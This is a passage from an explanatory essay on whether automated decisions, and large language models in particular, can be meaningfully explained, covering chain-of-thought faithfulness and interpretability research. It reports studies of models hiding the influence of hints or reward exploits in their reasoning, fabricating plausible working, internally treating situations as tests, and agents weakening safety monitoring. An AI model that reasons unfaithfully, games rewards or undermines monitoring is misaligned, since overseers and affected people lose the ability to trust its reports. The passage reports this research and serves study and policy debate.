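- The data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

The right to reasonable inferences would give B something that neither the GDPR nor a counterfactual provides, because the lender would have to defend its use of her time in the job. But the lender could honestly show that long-serving employees generally repay their loans and that its model is accurate overall, without noticing how the model treats people with her finances. B would need an explanation to know what to challenge, so the right works better alongside explanations than in place of them.

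Babic and colleagues (2026) go further in *Justifiability and AI*, arguing that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish between *motivating* reasons, which someone actually acts on, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an action. In their view, an effective explanation has to give motivating reasons, which post hoc methods can't provide, while a justification needs only normative reasons.

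This may make justification too easy. Suppose the parole model gives the prisoner a high score because of his postcode, and the board cites his violent record to justify keeping him in prison. His record may be a good reason, but if the board releases other men with the same record, it isn't why he is still in prison. The same problem arises in discrimination law when employers cite a respectable reason to hide the real one. A justification therefore needs some connection to what the model did, or at least a check that the board applies the stated reason to everyone.

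In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify whole systems instead of single decisions, because she thinks the usual explanations leave citizens dependent on others. A counterfactual explanation can help someone get what she wants, but only if she follows an instruction that she can't question. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey. Disclosing the model makes citizens and officials depend on experts to interpret it, and these experts often work for the companies that build such systems.

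Pamuk wants officials to justify what a system is designed to optimise, how well it does this, and how it distributes benefits and burdens, using standards that citizens have settled politically. Taylor (2023) recounts in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the calculation behind Britain's automated exam grades in 2020 took account of how well each school was expected to perform, so pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades. With that information, the public could object without understanding the formula. But a justification of the whole system would not tell a pupil whether her own grade was wrong.

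As another remedy for dependence, Vredenburgh would give people free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants. This would meet Pamuk's objection only if the experts were independent of both the agency and the company that built its model.

### Records and audits

Seeing a model's rules may not be enough to judge them. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes between an *inscrutable* model, which people can't understand even if they can inspect it, and a *nonintuitive* one, whose rules they can follow but can't make sense of. If the toy lender published a graph of how its model treats time in the job, the model would no longer be inscrutable to B, but she still couldn't tell whether the pattern in the graph was real. Intuition is a poor guide here, because machine learning is useful partly for finding patterns that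 nobody expected.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected. There are several other ways to record information about a system. A *model card*, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, is a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups. An *impact assessment* describes the harms an organisation expects and its plans for limiting them. An *audit* tests the system itself or its results. In the parole case, they could help as follows:

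| Record | What the prisoner's lawyer might learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Why the developers chose to predict arrests instead of convictions | Whether this choice raised his score |
| Model card | How accurate the model is for men of his age | Whether it is right about him |
| Impact assessment | Whether the board foresaw the risk of racial bias | What happened once the board started using the model |
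| Audit | Whether the board releases fewer prisoners from one group than from another | Why it didn't release him |

Taylor thinks society should evaluate automated systems mainly by their outcomes. People who want an explanation often want the reasons for a decision, and she argues that these are difficult or even impossible to extract from such systems.

Evaluating outcomes can give people considerable power. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a parole board that uses a model adopted the same rule and released 38% of black prisoners and 50% of white ones. The ratio would be 76%, so the board would have to justify its procedure, even if no prisoner knew anything about the model.

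But an audit by race and sex could easily miss B's problem. She could ask the auditors to compare applicants by their time in the job only if somebody first told her that it mattered.

### Challenging a decision without its reasons

Walmsley suggests that when nobody can understand how a system works, people should at least be able to challenge its outputs. He wants organisations to adopt policies that allow such challenges, and developers to design systems that can learn from them.

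He mentions two cases in which people noticed a system's biased results and acted on them. Google Translate used to translate gender-neutral Turkish sentences as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Anyone who knew Turkish could see the fault without knowing anything about the model, and Google Translate now offers more than one translation. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down applications containing words associated with women.

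The patient can also challenge a diagnosis without knowing the model's reasons, by asking for another scan or a biopsy. The prisoner has no comparable test, since he can't prove that he won't reoffend. Walmsley notes that courts have sometimes not let defendants cross-examine COMPAS as they could a human witness.

Vredenburgh argues that explanations and appeals depend on each other. People can't use an explanation to get a decision overturned if they have no way to appeal, and being able to appeal is of little use if they don't know whether they have grounds.

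## Do the criticisms apply to large language models?

Between 2016 and 2019, Mittelstadt and his co-authors mostly wrote about models that turn a person's data into a score or a category. A large language model (LLM) produces text instead. Engineers train it to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one, and it builds a reply one token at a time.

Suppose a lender replaces its toy network with an LLM that reads Applicant B's file and writes her refusal letter. The letter will probably include reasons, even though nobody fitted a second model to supply them. If B asks for more detail, the LLM will answer fluently. The lender could also run the LLM as an *agent*, which takes actions such as searching the web or sending emails. The refusal might then be the last of fifty steps.

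An LLM's answer in plain English does not explain how the model reached it, as Herrera (2025) points out in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*. He distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its truthfulness about the world and its plausibility to the reader. B might owe £50,000, and the lender might give this debt as the reason for refusing her even though it had no effect on the decision. Or the lender might cite a debt of £500,000 because the LLM had misread her file. If the misreading caused the refusal, that explanation would be false about B but faithful to the model. It would also be more useful to her, since she could get the mistake corrected.

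### Can a model explain itself?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that an LLM's account of its own answer is just more generated text. When a user asks why the model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts a plausible reply. That reply cannot reflect facts about the earlier run, such as which parameters mattered, unless the new run has access to them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this. Sarkar calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

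His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an LLM made by Anthropic, adds numbers and the explanation it gives. To add 36 and 59, the model combines two parallel calculations. One puts the total near 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

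Sarkar's conclusion still depends on his premise that the second run has no access to the first. In current LLMs, components called attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the computation behind an explanation can draw on some of the internal states behind the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much it does so. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, which sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to the abstract relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If so, some self-explanations could be genuine reports, but they could not cover most of the computation.

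### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many LLMs now write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Anthropic tested how faithful this text is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or planted in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign of accuracy.

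Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rates at which the models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some newer models acknowledge hints much more often than those in Anthropic's study. The comparison is rough because the rate depends on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges the hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

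Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, B would normally see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning.

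Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contained no hints. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 LLMs descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other LLMs then predicted each model's decision on a case that differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

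gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be 10/30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger.

Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have privileged access to themselves. But the same parameters produce both the decisions and the explanations, so an explanation could reflect the model's general tendencies without describing any particular computation. In the addition example, anyone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the 1 would predict its sums correctly, as long as it added correctly, but would be wrong about how it did so. In Mittelstadt's terms, a self-explanation can correctly describe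 a model's behaviour, which is mostly what B needs to know about, even if it misdescribes the model's functionality.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which killed the men again. Neither the decision nor the stated principle looks odd without the second case. But sex was not a typical source of such errors. In a task about predicting people's income, changes in education and occupation were more likely to make explanations misleading than changes in sex or race.

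Training can make LLMs' explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late", and checked whether each insertion changed the model's decision. They rewarded two small LLMs for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the decision and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a type of question the models had not trained on. But training on random words hardly helped with phrases expressing a user's opinion, or vice versa. In a separate experiment, the models learned to predict which insertions would change their decisions but still failed to mention them when explaining those decisions.

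Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained larger models in a similar way, with cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". An automated monitor improved by about 35 points on a 100-point scale at detecting from the reasoning whether a cue had affected the answer. But predictions improved by only 2 points when the tests used ordinary variations of a question instead of planted cues. The training also failed to carry over to cues that argued *against* an answer.

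Written reasoning is often informative, and engineers can improve it for the influences they think to test, but nobody thought to test influences like B's seven years in her job. A European lender that sent her the LLM's stated reasons without checking them could not be sure that it had explained the procedure it actually applied.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and look inside. Anthropic's *attribution graphs* are a leading method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers first build a more readable stand-in for part of the network:

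1. They train a substitute for the layers that process information at each token. It consists of up to 30 million *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Training minimises Σ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a penalty for active features, where y is the output of an original layer and ŷ is the substitute's attempt to match it.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they add error terms that make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong, and copy the original's attention patterns. The combined model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
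3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of the connection.
4. They remove the features that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of them, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
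6. They suppress or activate features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to a sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish by naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

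The researchers used the same method to catch unfaithful reasoning. They asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out, and told it what answer a person had got by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the person's answer to find an intermediate value that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. They admit they knew roughly what to look for, which an auditor might not.

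Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Is this another approximation?

The substitute is a simpler model that imitates a black box, the kind of model Mittelstadt and colleagues objected to in 2019. Without error terms, the best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Adding error terms makes the outputs match, but the two models may still compute them differently.

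Intervening on the original model answers much of the objection. When the link from Texas to Austin was known only from the graph, nobody knew whether the original model shared it, so it was a neutral analogy, a term Mittelstadt and colleagues borrowed from Hesse. The Sacramento experiment showed that the model shared the link, which made it a positive analogy. LIME also runs the original model, but only on altered inputs, so it can't test a claim about an intermediate step.

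The answer covers only what the researchers test. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with what happens when the first feature is switched off in the original model. They found a correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from perfect, and errors grow as effects spread through later layers. The graph also leaves out some steps. When the model correctly picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how it identified the correct option. That happens in the attention layers, which the method copies without explaining.

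Later work has filled some of these gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, traces the causes of attention without using a replacement model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how Anthropic and researchers from several other organisations, including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the graphs.

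A newer method translates internal states into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an LLM to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. More accurate reconstructions earned higher rewards. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's internal states, but not its text, indicated that it was treating a situation as a test.

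These descriptions are also generated text, so Sarkar's worry applies to them too. The reconstruction test gives them a connection to the model's internal state that ordinary self-explanations lack. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods.

The most optimistic view is that no second model is necessary. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. For example, a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape that they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. He reports that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.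 If he is right, researchers can study the original network directly, and the objection to approximations no longer applies.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the training study, considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to concentrating on specific practical problems, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

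Even a network made entirely of readable neurons would not give B an explanation, because someone would still have to pick out the few that mattered to her refusal and describe them in words she understood. An LLM could write that description. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests using LLMs to put faithful technical explanations into plain language. It warns that the LLM may leave things out or invent causes, and calls for an independent check of the result.

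### Plausible but false

Mittelstadt's work on LLMs is mostly about whether people should believe the models' output. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) introduce the term "careless speech" for output that sounds confident and helpful but contains small errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about oversimplifications that readers don't notice, which could gradually degrade what society knows.

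Wachter and colleagues trace the problem to how companies build LLMs. The training text includes jokes, opinions and falsehoods, and the model learns what people commonly write, which is often true but only incidentally. Companies then adjust the model according to human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that sound assertive or match their own beliefs. Wachter and colleagues compare the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech intended to convince without regard for its truth.

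The claim that LLMs have no internal conception of confidence goes too far. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote a refusal to answer. These features are active by default, but features for a familiar person or topic suppress them. When asked which sport an invented person plays, the model declined to guess. Such signals are imperfect, but a company could use them to warn readers about uncertain answers.

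Wachter and colleagues found that EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that most apply only to particular professions and sectors. They propose a new duty for LLM providers, drawing partly on a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. According to a University of Oxford summary (2024), this duty would include openness about training data and fine-tuning, as well as fact-checking and confidence scores built into the output.

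The duty would only partly help B. It concerns truth about the world, so it should catch the letter that inflates her debt tenfold. But if a letter states her debt correctly and wrongly gives it as the reason for the decision, checking the letter against her file would reveal no error. That letter is also more persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found LLMs' self-explanations convincing even when the model's prediction was wrong. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues worried that lay people would not know the limits of an approximation. A SHAP value of −0.01 at least looks as if it needs an expert to interpret it, whereas an LLM's letter reads as if a loan officer wrote it.

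Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports on the model. Sarkar similarly thinks these explanations can prompt users to think critically. This works for a doctor who can compare the arguments for two diagnoses with her own examination of the patient. But while B can judge whether her debt is a good reason to refuse her, she can't judge whether the LLM based its decision on it.

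### What would a contrastive explanation look like?

The toy lender can only approve or refuse B, so her question is why it refused her instead of approving her. A letter could have been written in countless other ways, so B might ask why it contains a refusal, why it mentions her debt instead of her job, or why it is so curt. Each question needs its own answer.

Once she has chosen a question, the lender can answer it by changing her application and running the LLM again. It has to do this many times, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. It also has to check how far the output depends on mere wording, since even a missing comma can change an LLM's answer. A search for the smallest change that reverses the decision might otherwise find only the comma. With invented figures, the results might be:

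| Version of B's application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| Same facts, reworded | 89 |
| £3,000 less debt | 88 |
| Two years in the job instead of seven | 11 |

If the letter gave her debt as the reason, this test would show that the letter was wrong. Taking £3,000 off her debt makes about as much difference as rewording the application, while changing her time in the job nearly always gets her the loan. The lender can truthfully tell her, "With two years in your job instead of seven, we would probably have approved you." The lender has to say "probably" because the language model, unlike the toy network, can give different answers to the same application.

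The same approach works for text that contains no decision. An employee may suspect that an LLM wrote her a lukewarm reference because she is a woman. A single letter cannot show this, but she could ask her employer to generate a hundred references from her file and a hundred from the same file with a man's name, then compare how often the letters in each set praise the employee's ability.

An agent's action is harder to explain, because the step that decided it may have come much earlier. Suppose the lender's agent searches for B's employer, opens a page about a bankrupt company with a similar name, and refuses the loan forty steps later. If the lender changed her income or debt and started again, the agent might take different steps and never reveal the mistake. The lender would do better to restart the agent from just before it opened the page, give it the right page, and see whether it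 still refuses. To find out why the agent chose the wrong page, the lender would have to go back another step and vary the search results.

Such tests require a record of everything the agent saw and did. They also require a copy of its surroundings in which to run it again, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A lender that kept only the final letter could not run these tests. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why two agents weakened its safety monitoring, which suggests that even a leading developer can struggle to answer such questions.

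The agent's written reasoning may point to the right step, but it can also omit important factors. In part of Anthropic's 2025 study, models learned during training to exploit hints that earned them rewards, but this appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Young also cites the counterargument that reasoning can help people spot dangerous behaviour without matching the computation exactly. If the lender's agent wrote "the employer is bankrupt" at step eleven, an investigator would know where to start, even if that was not why it refused her.
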